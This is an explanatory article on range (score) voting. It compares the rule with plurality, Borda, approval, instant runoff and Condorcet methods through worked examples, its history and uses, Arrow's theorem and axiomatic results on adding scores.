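# Range voting compared with Condorcet and majority-based rules

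## What is range voting, and which rules is it compared with?

Range voting, also called score voting, elects a single winner. Each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. French researchers study the same rule under the name evaluative voting, often with a short scale such as 0, 1, 2. Most other voting rules use less information from each voter, either a vote for one candidate or a ranking of the candidates.

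Supporters of range voting think the extra detail matters because scores, unlike rankings, can show that a voter likes two candidates almost equally. Critics usually object that a candidate can lose on total score even when more than half of the voters like that candidate best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces a dispute of this kind to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to choose a winner from voters' rankings.

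### The ballot and the count

On a range ballot, the voter marks one number in the row beside each candidate's name. Two candidates may get the same number. Voters don't have to use the top or bottom of the scale, but those who leave part of it unused give up some influence. The counters add up each candidate's numbers, and the candidate with the highest total wins. There are no further rounds or eliminations.

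The end points of the scale are largely arbitrary. *Range voting* (Smith, 2000) uses scores from −1 to +1, so a ballot in a five-candidate race might read +1, −1, +0.3, −0.9, +1. If everyone scores every candidate, shifting or stretching the whole scale changes every total in the same way and leaves the winner unchanged. The number of steps does matter, because on a scale of 0, 1, 2, a voter who finds a candidate slightly better than middling has to round.

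Blanks complicate the count. When every voter scores every candidate, a candidate's average is just the total divided by the number of ballots, and the two measures pick the same winner. They can part ways once some voters skip some names. One solution is to treat a blank as the lowest score. That keeps totals and averages in step, but it puts a candidate whom few voters know on a level with one whom they detest. (On a scale from −1 to +1, a blank that counts as 0 lands in the middle instead, so the rules have to spell out which they mean.)

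The other solution is to ignore blanks and average only the scores a candidate receives. This avoids penalizing little-known candidates, but it can elect someone whom very few voters scored. Suppose all 1,000 voters score the best-known candidate, who averages 7. An obscure candidate who gets a 10 from three relatives and blanks from the other 997 voters averages 10 and wins, despite having a total of 30 against 7,000. A rule based on these averages therefore needs to set a minimum number of ratings for a winner, such as a fixed share of the voters.

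### Rules that add up points

Several familiar rules also choose a winner by adding up voters' numbers, as range voting does. Smith groups them in one class. Each voter submits one list of numbers from a fixed set of permitted lists, the counters add the lists together, and the candidate with the largest sum wins. The rules differ only in which lists they permit.

Under plurality, the usual rule in British and most American elections, each voter gives one candidate a 1 and every other candidate a 0. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

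Approval voting is range voting with only two possible scores, 0 and 1. A voter can give a 1 to as many candidates as they like. A three-candidate race has eight possible approval ballots, two of which (approving everyone and approving no one) cannot affect the result. With range scores from 0 to 10, the same race has 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331, possible ballots.

The Borda count also gives candidates points, but the voter does not choose how many. The voter ranks the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked lower on that ballot. With three candidates, the points are always 2, 1 and 0. Two voters who rank the candidates in the same order submit the same ballot, even if one thinks the second choice is nearly perfect and the other thinks that candidate is barely tolerable. Under range voting, they could give that candidate different scores.

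Because range voting adds up scores, a polling station can report one running total per candidate. Smith points out that a rule that transfers votes may require the station to send far more information to the central count.

### Rules that look for a majority

Under the two-round system, voters choose one candidate, and if nobody gets more than half of the votes, the top two meet in a second election. Instant runoff works similarly but uses a single ranked ballot. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of their ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Alaska and Maine use instant runoff in some elections (Stairs 2024, *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?*).

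A small set of ballots from Angelo State University shows how these rules can diverge:

- 14 voters rank Jana first, Kurt second, Lisa third.
- 7 voters rank Kurt first, Lisa second, Jana third.
- 11 voters rank Lisa first, Jana second, Kurt third.

Plurality elects Jana, with 14 votes out of 32. Under instant runoff, Kurt drops out, Kurt's seven ballots pass to Lisa, and Lisa beats Jana by 18 to 14. The two-round system gives the same result if nobody changes their mind between the rounds.

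Condorcet compared candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner would beat every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet loser would lose to every other candidate. A majority favourite, the first choice of more than half the voters, is always a Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner need not be a majority favourite, because a candidate with few first choices can win every pairing on second preferences.

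There may also be no Condorcet winner. In the ballots above, Jana beats Kurt by 25 to 7, Kurt beats Lisa by 21 to 11, and Lisa beats Jana by 18 to 14, so the majorities form a cycle. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and these methods differ in how they handle cycles. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, regardless of margin, which leaves a three-way tie here. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Here that is Jana, who loses only to Lisa, by four votes.

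### Five voters and three candidates

Range voting and majority rule can produce different winners in an election with just five voters. Suppose three voters score A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, and the other two score A at 0, B at 10 and C at 5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting (total) | 30 | 44 | 10 | B |
| Range voting (average) | 6 | 8.8 | 2 | B |
| Plurality (first choices) | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
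| Two-round system and instant runoff | majority in the first count | – | – | A |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

A is the majority favourite, as the first choice of three of the five voters. A is also the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 3 to 2. C loses to both A and B, so C is the Condorcet loser. Range voting elects B by a wide margin, because no voter scores B below 8 and two voters put A at the bottom.

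Borda also elects B, but it uses only the voters' rankings. If the three A supporters had scored B at 1 instead of 8, their rankings would be the same and B would still win the Borda count by 7 to 6. Under range voting, B's total would fall to 23 and A would win with 30, because range voting takes into account the size of the gap between a voter's first and second choices.

The result under approval voting depends on how highly voters must rate a candidate before approving them. If they approve every candidate they would score 5 or higher, B wins with five approvals, ahead of A with three and C with two. If they approve only their favourite, their ballots are the same as plurality ballots and A wins.

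### Where the rule came from

The idea of letting each voter grade every option is older than its current names. Albert Heckscher, a Danish lawyer, proposed a version in a dissertation that the University of Copenhagen accepted in 1892. In his "immanent method", each voter assigned any number from −1 to +1 to each alternative, to imitate how a single person weighs a decision. According to *Albert Heckscher on collective decision-making* (Lagerspetz, 2014), Heckscher knew the work of Borda and Condorcet well and wrote about cyclical majorities and strategic voting.

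Smith's paper of December 2000, written at the NEC research institute in Princeton, used the same interval. It compared range voting with plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff, Copeland and many other rules, testing 31 rules by computer simulation. Smith concluded that range voting served voters best.

A few years later, the Munich economist Claude Hillinger reached a similar position from economic theory. In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, Hillinger (2005) criticized how theorists had used Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule based on rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once. Hillinger rejected the premise that voting should start from rankings and argued for adding scores, in the tradition of utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of people's welfare. The 2005 paper treats range voting as the kind of "utilitarian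 voting" that permits every number in an interval. A later note, *Utilitarian voting*, gives "range voting" and "utilitarian voting" the same meaning and leaves the number of scores open, with approval voting as the two-score case. Hillinger preferred three scores: −1, 0 and 1.

### Who uses it

Range voting with more than two scores is used mostly by private bodies. The Bavarian branch of Germany's Pirate Party used a 0 to 10 scale to fill places on its list for the 2025 federal election, from the fourth place down. According to the meeting's minutes, candidates were ranked by average score, and anyone who averaged below 5 was left off the list. A candidate with only a handful of ratings could still meet this minimum. The Green Party of Utah elected officers on a 0 to 9 scale in 2017. The rules of the 89th Academy Awards prescribed "reweighted range voting" for choosing the five nominees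 for visual effects. In this variant for filling several places, a ballot loses weight once candidates scored highly on it have won a place.

The straw polls in which the UN Security Council tests candidates for Secretary-General resemble range voting only in their ballot, though lists of its uses often include them. Security Council Report (2026), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, traces the polls to a deadlock in 1981. After 16 inconclusive formal ballots, the Council's president asked the five permanent members to mark the candidates they would "discourage" and all 15 members to mark those they would "encourage". The present ballot has three options. Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) described one paper per candidate for the July 2026 poll, with the choices "encouraged", "discouraged"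 and "no opinion expressed".

The Council does not add these marks into a score that decides the winner. To win its recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that in the tenth poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 "encourage" and 4 "discourage" votes, Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana each had 8 and 5, and Rafael Grossi of Argentina had 7 and 8. With +1 for encouragement, −1 for discouragement and 0 for no opinion, Grynspan scores +7 and the runners-up +3 each, so she would have won under range voting. But two of her four "discourage" votes came from permanent members, and on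 4 December the Council still had no candidate to recommend.

No government is known to fill a single-seat public office today by range voting with more than two scores. The closest example is the election of Latvia's parliament, the Saeima. A voter picks one party's list and may then put a plus beside some names and strike out others, which amounts to a three-score ballot. These marks determine only which candidates fill the seats the party wins through proportional representation.

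Approval voting has a longer record in public elections. Greeks elected their parliament by a form of it from 1864 into the 1920s. Fargo, North Dakota, became the first US city to adopt it, through a ballot initiative in 2018, and used it in three city elections. State legislators passed a ban in 2023, which Governor Doug Burgum vetoed as an intrusion on local control, but a second attempt succeeded. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) bars approval voting and ranked-choice voting from every local, state and federal election in the state, and voids any conflicting city or county ordinance. It passed the House by 75 to 16 and the Senate by 38 to 8, and a new governor signed it on 16 April 2025. The bill's sponsor objected that approval voting favours "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard stances, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill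 doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025).

Missouri's voters banned approval and ranked-choice voting in November 2024, according to KCUR's *Missouri passes Amendment 7 to ban ranked choice and non-citizen voting* (2024), but St. Louis still has approval voting because of an exemption. The exemption covers nonpartisan city elections, like those in St. Louis, where an ordinance already in force sent more than one candidate from a preliminary vote to a final one. A sponsor of the measure told Michigan Public (2024) that the exemption was part of a compromise to get the measure through the legislature.

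In the city's hybrid system, voters approve as many candidates as they like in a primary, and the top two go on to a general election in which each voter has one vote. In the first such primary for mayor, in March 2021, Reason counted 69,607 approvals on 44,538 ballots, or about 1.6 per voter. In March 2025 Cara Spencer led the primary with 23,785 approvals to 11,582 for the incumbent, Tishaura Jones, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2025). Spencer then won the April general election, an ordinary majority vote between the two, by 32,162 to 17,974.

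## What do scores express that rankings cannot, and can they be added up?

A voter who must rank three candidates without ties has six possible ballots to choose from. If the rules allow ties, there are 13: the six strict orders, three with two candidates tied for first, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. Approval voting offers eight possible ballots, and range voting on a 0 to 10 scale offers 1,331.

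Each strict ranking corresponds to 165 of those 1,331 ballots, each ranking with one tied pair to 55, and the three-way tie to 11. A voter whose order is A, B, C might write 10, 9, 0, or 10, 1, 0, or 3, 2, 1. Macé (2015) points out in *Voting with Evaluations* that a ranking can be worked out from scores between 0 and 1, but not the scores from the ranking. This holds only when the scale is fine enough. A very short scale gives different information from a ranking, but not strictly more, since a voter cannot put three candidates in order on an approval ballot.

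Most of the extra information concerns strength of preference. If a voter gives the favourite 10 and the last choice 0, the middle candidate's score shows which of the two that candidate is closer to, and by how much. The 1,331 possible ballots have only 331 different effects on the race, because adding the same number to all of a voter's scores raises every total equally. A ballot of 10, 8, 3, for example, has the same effect as 7, 5, 0. Under approval voting, ballots can have seven different effects.

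Political scientists have long wanted to know how strongly voters feel. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) cites Robert Dahl's question of whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares far more about the outcome than the majority does. A ranked ballot cannot reveal such a case. Voters also seem to value being able to express more on the ballot, according to *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020).

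Scores also let voters record ties, and many voters do so. Balinski and Laraki describe an experiment in the French town of Orsay, held beside the first round of the 2007 presidential election, in which voters graded the candidates. Of the 1,733 valid ballots, 23.3% gave the centrist François Bayrou and the socialist Ségolène Royal the same grade, and about half of those put both at the top. Another 17.9% graded Bayrou level with the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy. A strict ranking would have forced all these voters to invent an order, though some may have had a slight preference that the grades were too coarse to show. A ranked ballot that permits ties would also have captured them, but recording strength of preference requires scores.

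### Arrow's theorem and the ballots it covers

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the group. With at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete group ranking, without cycles, from every possible combination of voters' rankings.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
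- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Ranking candidates by head-to-head majorities fails the opening condition, because majorities can form a cycle. The Borda count avoids cycles but fails independence. In the five-voter example, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two B supporters move C from second place to last, A beats B by 8 to 7, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B.

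Range voting does not fit Arrow's description, because two electorates with identical rankings can have different range winners if the gaps between their scores differ. If Arrow's conditions are restated in terms of scores, range voting meets all of them. Totals are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. If every voter scores X above Y, X's total is higher. The order of X and Y depends only on the scores those two receive. With two or more voters, nobody is a dictator, because the others can always outweigh one voter's small preference.

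Hillinger goes further in *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, arguing that all voting methods work with numbers and so lie outside Arrow's theorem. But the theorem still applies to the Borda count, because the rankings alone determine its points. Borda fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the theorem implies.

### Removing a candidate, raising a score, turning out

Independence means that deleting a losing candidate from completed range ballots leaves the other totals, and therefore the winner, unchanged. In the five-voter example, B leads A by 44 to 30 with or without C. Under the Borda count, deleting a losing candidate can change the winner. If C is deleted from the same voters' rankings, A wins by 3 points to 2.

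Adding up scores brings two further guarantees. Raising a candidate's score on one ballot raises that candidate's total but no one else's, so it can never make a winning candidate lose. And a voter who scores sincerely can never get a worse result by voting. If X would win without this voter's ballot but Y wins with it, the ballot must have given Y more points than X, which means the voter prefers Y.

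Instant runoff offers neither guarantee. Smith counts it as a disadvantage of the rule that ranking a candidate higher can reduce that candidate's chances. Take 100 voters:

- 34 rank X first, Y second, Z third.
- 32 rank Y first, Z second, X third.
- 34 rank Z first, Y second, X third.

Y has the fewest first choices and drops out, and Z beats X by 66 to 34. If three of X's supporters stay at home, X drops out instead and Y beats Z by 63 to 34, so those three voters get their second choice rather than their last. If they instead vote but move Z from last place to first, X still drops out, with 31 first choices, and Y beats Z by 63 to 37, so Z loses because three voters ranked it higher.

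Plurality, approval voting and the Borda count share range voting's two guarantees because they also add points. The guarantees depend on totals and can fail when the rules ignore blanks and compare averages instead. Suppose nine voters have scored X, for an average of 9, and 1,000 voters have scored Y, for an average of 8.95. One more voter gives X an 8 and Y a 5. X's average falls to 8.9 while Y's stays close to 8.95, so Y wins even though the new voter preferred X.

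### Which assumptions lead to adding scores

None of this shows that scores should be added. One could instead compare candidates' median or lowest scores. Several theorists have therefore looked for a set of conditions that only the sum satisfies.

Macé considers scores anywhere between 0 and 1, at least three voters, and rules that compare two candidates using only those candidates' own scores. That restriction already builds in independence. Four conditions then imply that the rule must add something up:

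- Exchanging ballots between voters changes nothing.
- A candidate whom no voter scores below a rival, and whom at least one voter scores above that rival, ranks higher.
- Tiny changes in scores do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- A voter who gives two candidates the same score has no effect on their order, whether that score is high or low.

A rule that squared every score before adding would also satisfy these four conditions, so they do not yet require adding the scores themselves. Macé rules out such variants with two more conditions. If two candidates tie, they must still tie after all their scores shrink by the same factor, and also after every score *s* becomes 1 − *s*.

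Suppose X gets 0.6 and 0.8 from two voters, Y gets 0 and 1, and all other voters score the two equally. The squares of these scores add up to 1 for each candidate, so X and Y tie under squaring, and they still tie if every score is halved. But when each *s* becomes 1 − *s*, X's squares add up to 0.2 and Y's still add up to 1, so squaring fails the last condition. Macé's reason for this condition is that a score of 0.7 can count as 0.7 of a vote for a candidate or as 0.3 of a vote against, and a rule should treat both readings alike. Only the plain sum meets all six conditions.

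For scales with a fixed number of steps, Macé needs only two conditions. One is the same requirement that higher scores help. The other, "compensation", is that a candidate's standing stays the same when one voter moves them up a step and another moves them down a step. Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu reached a similar result in 2012 with a condition that, according to Macé, plays the same role. Macé's version also covers verbal grades, which it turns into equally spaced numbers. The published paper, *Voting with evaluations* (Macé 2018), keeps the results for both kinds of scale. The result for fixed steps depends almost entirely on compensation, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who doubts that one voter's step up is worth another voter's step down will reject that condition.

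Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, starts from what happens when electorates merge. The key condition is "reinforcement": if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same winner, the two groups together must choose that winner as well. Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, had shown that, given a form of equal treatment of candidates, the rules with this property are exactly those that add up points of some kind. The 2014 result adds equal treatment of voters and three more conditions, which the advocates' page *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting* explains in plain terms:

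- "Overwhelming majority" means that if one group of voters is copied often enough, its choice prevails, and the remaining voters can at most break its ties.
- "No minority overrides" means that a single voter cannot always change the result.
- "Maximal expressiveness" means that no other rule meeting the conditions contains all of this rule's ballots, with the same results, and more besides.

The scale has end points because of the ban on overrides. If voters could write any number, a single voter could always write one large enough to decide the election. Maximal expressiveness separates range voting from simpler rules. Approval voting meets the other conditions, but its ballots allow only the two extreme scores of a range ballot. Someone who sees no value in giving voters more ways to fill in a ballot can accept the rest of Pivato's list and stay with approval voting. Macé adds that Pivato's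 earlier theorem leaves open how much each score counts, so it does not distinguish adding up the scores from adding up their squares.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive a different sum in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start with each person's preferences among lotteries, which measure strength of preference without asking for a number. If a voter is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, then B lies 80% of the way from C up to A. They prove that only one method satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. It sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, places the others in between, and adds the resulting values across people.

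Dhillon and Mertens explain that their main change to Arrow's conditions is to let the group's choice respond to strength of preference. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) restate it in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, the new independence condition requires the order of the remaining options to stay the same after one is removed only if everyone regards the removed option as equal to some lottery among those that remain. This is much weaker than Arrow's independence. The result therefore supports range voting only among voters who rescale their scores to fill the whole range, and it does not guarantee that the winner stays the same when a loser withdraws.

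### Is one voter's 7 another voter's 7?

The usual objection to all these sums is that scores from different people may not measure the same thing. One voter's 7 might express warm support and another's mild approval. Arrow took a hard line on the underlying question, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes. ("Utility" here means a number for how good an outcome is for a person.)

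In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds if a rule can use the strength of each person's preferences but cannot compare one person's utilities with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) summarize this result in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*.

Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees but measure the same temperatures. Similarly, if each voter's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit, restating one voter's numbers on another scale changes nothing real, so it must not change the group's choice. D'Aspremont and Gevers show why this requirement leads to a dictator. Because the zeros are arbitrary, only the gap between a voter's numbers for X and Y can matter. If the group must also follow unanimous preferences, it has to rank X above Y whenever a weighted sum of those gaps favours X.

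Suppose one voter with a positive weight prefers X, everyone else prefers Y, and X wins because the lone voter's utility gap between the two is large. Restating everyone else's utilities in units a thousand times smaller makes their gaps a thousand times larger numerically but changes nothing real, so X must still win. The same holds for a factor of a million or any other number, which is possible only if the other voters' weights are all zero and the lone voter is therefore a dictator.

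D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that adding utilities requires the same unit for everyone, though the zeros may differ from person to person. With a common unit, a rule that treats voters alike and follows unanimous preferences must add utilities.

The problem is therefore that voters differ in how far apart they space their scores, so the objection about the two 7s is slightly wrong. A cautious voter who writes 6, 5, 4 has one fifth as much influence on the contest between the top and bottom candidates as a voter who writes 10, 5, 0, even if the two feel equally strongly. Harsh or generous grading alone does no harm, because a ballot of 5, 3, 0 has the same effect as 10, 8, 5.

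Supporters can reply that an election need only give voters equal power, and range voting does so. Everyone can choose from the same set of ballots, and on a 0 to 10 scale nobody can move one candidate more than ten points relative to another. Smith accepts bounded scores because without them a single dishonest voter could wreck the count by claiming an enormous utility for some candidate. Balinski and Laraki, who prefer medians to sums, likewise argue that treating voters equally means confining them all to the same set of grades. The cautious voter could have written 10, 5, 0 and chose not to. But equal power is a modest virtue, since plurality and the Borda count also provide it. It also gives a voter whose livelihood depends on the result no more weight than one who is mildly curious about it.

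A related reply is that scores are votes and are not meant to measure welfare. On this view, a voter who gives a 7 is instructing the counters to add seven points, and the 7 needs no more shared meaning than an X on a plurality ballot. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly distinguish political decisions, in which a group has to accept people's preferences as they are, from judgments about which outcome is best for society. They allow that adding up scores may have merits as a voting rule even where it is a poor guide to social welfare.

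The reply works, but it removes a large part of the case for using scores, because if scores are only votes, the highest total no longer shows that the winner makes people best off. Supporters who want to claim that range voting maximizes welfare still need a one-point difference to be at least roughly comparable across voters.

In a large electorate, scores may only need to be roughly comparable between voters. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) shows that when a large population meets certain statistical conditions, voting rules can often choose an option with the highest total utility or close to it, even with very noisy information about how one person's utilities compare with another's. If cautious scorers are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters, they weaken every side alike. But if one party's supporters score more cautiously than the other's, the errors do not cancel,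 however large the electorate. Pivato's argument also covers the Borda count, so it supports adding up points in general more than range voting in particular.

### What happens when voters rescale

Voters can make their steps more comparable by rescaling, which gives everyone's best candidate a 10 and worst candidate a 0. A voter's new score for a candidate is 10 × (old score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score). This keeps the voter's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between candidates, whereas exaggeration misreports those sizes. But the highest and lowest scores depend on who is running, so the rescaled scores do too.

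In the five-voter example, everyone's scores already run from 0 to 10. When C withdraws, the three A supporters are left with A at 10 and B at 8. If they rescale, B drops to 0. The two B supporters already have B at 10 and A at 0, so their scores don't change.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is running | 30 | 44 | 10 | B |
| C withdraws, scores stay fixed | 30 | 44 | – | B |
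| C withdraws, one A supporter rescales | 30 | 36 | – | B |
| C withdraws, two A supporters rescale | 30 | 28 | – | A |
| C withdraws, everyone rescales | 30 | 20 | – | A |

Although C was last by a wide margin, C's departure changes the winner. The A supporters have good reason to rescale their scores, because a voter who keeps the two remaining candidates at 10 and 8 uses only a fifth of the available influence.

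No other formula for filling the scale would avoid this. With two candidates left, every voter who has a preference gives one of them 10 and the other 0, so the contest becomes an ordinary majority vote. In the earlier election with Jana, Kurt and Lisa, each candidate would lose a head-to-head vote to one of the others. So whoever wins the three-way race would lose to one of the other two if the third dropped out.

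Dhillon and Mertens accept the loss of independence. Their paper opens with a quotation arguing that if comparisons between people must rest on preferences alone, independence must be given up, because the strength of someone's preference for X over Y shows only in how both compare with other options. Macé answers that rescaling makes sense when people have no common scale, but that a range ballot already gives them one. This answer requires voters to keep the same idea of what a 7 means, whoever else is running. Survey evidence suggests that scores do stay fairly stable when candidates are added, although survey respondents, unlike the A supporters here, do not risk losing an election.

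## When does range voting pass over the candidate a majority prefers?

Range voting and majority rule can disagree about two candidates because only range voting counts the size of the difference between each voter's scores. In the five-voter example, subtracting each voter's score for B from their score for A gives +2, +2, +2, −10 and −10. These differences add up to −14, so A finishes 14 points behind B under range voting. Majority rule counts only the signs, and three of the five are positive, so A wins.

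The range voting result therefore depends on the sign of the mean difference, here −2.8, while the majority result depends on the sign of the median difference, here +2. A few large negative differences can pull the mean below zero without changing the median.

Suppose *m* voters prefer A, by an average of *a* points, and *n* voters prefer B, by an average of *b* points. A has the higher total if *m* × *a* is greater than *n* × *b*. With a 60–40 majority for A, B wins if *b* is more than one and a half times *a*. In the five-voter example, *b* is five times *a*.

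The number of steps on the scale limits how large a majority can lose. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, voters who show a preference for A must score A at least one point above B, while those who prefer B can score B at most ten points above A. B can win only if A's supporters make up less than 10/11, or about 91%, of the voters who score the two differently. The limit is two thirds on a scale from 0 to 2, and 99% on a scale from 0 to 99. Under approval voting it is one half, so approval totals always agree with the majority visible on the ballots. Approval voting can still pass over a majority's choice, because voters who approve both A and B don't show which one they prefer.

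### When the two rules agree

If every voter puts the same number of points between A and B, the larger group wins under both rules. The rules also cannot pick opposite winners when the voters' differences (A's score minus B's) are symmetric around some centre, as +6, +4, +2, 0 and −2 are around +2. Voters equally far above and below the centre average out to it, so the mean difference equals the centre. If the centre is positive, A wins under range voting. At least half the voters are at the centre or above, so at least half prefer A, and a majority vote might tie but cannot go to B.

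A large enough average lead also guarantees agreement. The mean and median of a set of numbers are never more than one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) apart. So if A's average lead over B is greater than the standard deviation of the differences, the median must favour A too. In the five-voter example, B's average lead of 2.8 is less than the standard deviation of about 5.9, so agreement is not guaranteed.

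Pivato (2015), in *Condorcet meets Bentham*, extends this reasoning to whole elections. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato had called a set of voters' utilities "reasonable" if the mean and median utility differences have the same sign for every pair of candidates. In that case, the majority prefers whichever candidate in a pair has the higher total utility, so the candidate with the highest total beats all the others and is the Condorcet winner. Range voting would elect the same candidate if voters reported their utilities as scores in a common unit.

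Pivato also shows that this condition is very likely to hold in large electorates if voters' utilities are independent random draws from one distribution, and the mean and median utility differences in that distribution have the same sign for each pair of candidates. The probability approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Bell-shaped distributions meet these assumptions if no two candidates have the same average utility. Many spatial models do too, such as those in which voters form a bell-shaped cloud and their utility falls with the square of a candidate's distance.

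In Pivato's numerical example, with seven candidates and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%. This assumes that the average gap between any two candidates is at least about a third of the standard deviation of voters' differences. If the closest pair were only a hundredth of a standard deviation apart, the formula would require about ten million voters for the same guarantee.

Having more voters reduces the role of chance but does not correct a lopsided pattern of opinion. If each of the five voters in the example represented a million people, the mean would still be −2.8 and the median +2. Pivato leaves the question of which distributions describe real electorates to empirical research.

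Where the condition does hold, it weakens the case for collecting scores, because a Condorcet method needs only rankings to find the candidate with the highest total utility, without having to determine whether one voter's 7 means the same as another's.

### Three failures, from mild to severe

Range voting can miss a Condorcet winner even when no candidate is a majority favourite. Suppose nine voters score three candidates as follows:

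| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 41 |

C beats A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3, so C is the Condorcet winner, even though only two voters rank it first. Range voting elects A. Plurality and instant runoff do too, since C has the fewest first choices. If the other seven voters had scored C at 6 instead of 3, C would have won under range voting with 62 points.

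Passing over a majority favourite is more serious, because more than half the voters agree on whom they like best. If voters are sincere, a majority favourite always wins on the first count under plurality, the two-round system and instant runoff. Under range voting, a majority favourite can lose even when the scale is very short. El Ouafdi, Lepelley and Smaoui (2020), in *On the Condorcet efficiency of evaluative voting (and other voting rules)*, give an example with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Three voters give A a 2, B a 1 and C a 0, while two voters give B a 2 and both A and C a 0. B wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five voters like A best.

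Range voting can also elect a Condorcet loser. In another example from El Ouafdi and colleagues, two voters give B a 2 and the others 0, and three voters give A and C a 1 each and B a 0. B wins with 4 points to 3 for each rival, yet a majority of three voters prefers both A and C to B.

B wins only because the three voters didn't give A and C the top score. If they had rescaled their scores, A and C would have 6 points each and B would still have 4. The short scale also makes it doubtful that B is the best choice even by utilitarian standards. If the three voters had rounded 1.4 down to 1, and B's two supporters had rounded 1.6 up to 2, the unrounded totals would be 4.2 each for A and C and 3.2 for B.

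Several other rules share some of these failures. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, checked 17 rules, including these eight:

| Rule | Can miss a Condorcet winner | Can miss a majority favourite | Can elect a Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | yes | yes | yes |
| Approval voting | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda | yes | yes | no |
| Plurality | yes | no | yes |
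| Two-round system | yes | no | no |
| Instant runoff | yes | no | no |
| Minimax | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | no | no | no |

Minimax can elect a Condorcet loser only when the other candidates beat one another in a cycle by wide margins, while the Condorcet loser loses to each of them narrowly.

The Borda count cannot elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. A candidate's Borda points equal the number of votes they get across all their head-to-head contests, and a Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes in each, so their total must be below average. Range voting can elect a Condorcet loser because its totals are not tied to head-to-head votes in this way.

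With only two candidates, the three failures coincide. In Felsenthal's example, five voters score X at 2, 2, 2, 3 and 10 and Y at 1, 1, 1, 10 and 7, on a scale from 1 to 10. Y wins with an average of 4.0 to X's 3.8, although four of the five voters prefer X. X is therefore the majority favourite and the Condorcet winner, and Y is the Condorcet loser.

### Are these results faults?

Felsenthal marks three of range voting's failures as "especially intolerable": failing to elect a majority favourite, electing a Condorcet loser and electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last. He regards the first and last as "cardinal sins" that rule out a method however rarely they occur. He is less severe about failing to elect a Condorcet winner who is not a majority favourite, and says the weight given to this failure should depend partly on how likely it is.

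Felsenthal admits that judging the severity of a voting rule's failures is largely subjective, but claims a "wide consensus" on which ones are "especially intolerable". A survey of specialists casts doubt on that. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) reports that when Jean-François Laslier asked 22 prominent electoral theorists which rules they would recommend, approval voting and instant runoff came out ahead. Yet approval voting has four of these failures in Felsenthal's table, more than any other rule. Instant runoff has a different one, since ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose.

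Condorcet methods avoid range voting's failures but have others. Under all the main Condorcet methods in Felsenthal's review, voters can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A candidate who wins two districts separately can also lose when their ballots are combined. Neither can happen under range voting. Darlington replies that the turnout problem arises under Condorcet methods only when majorities form a cycle, which is rare. Felsenthal similarly finds a failure easier to tolerate if it requires a cycle than if it can occur when there is a Condorcet winner. Range voting can pass over a majority favourite without any cycle, so on this point Condorcet methods do better.

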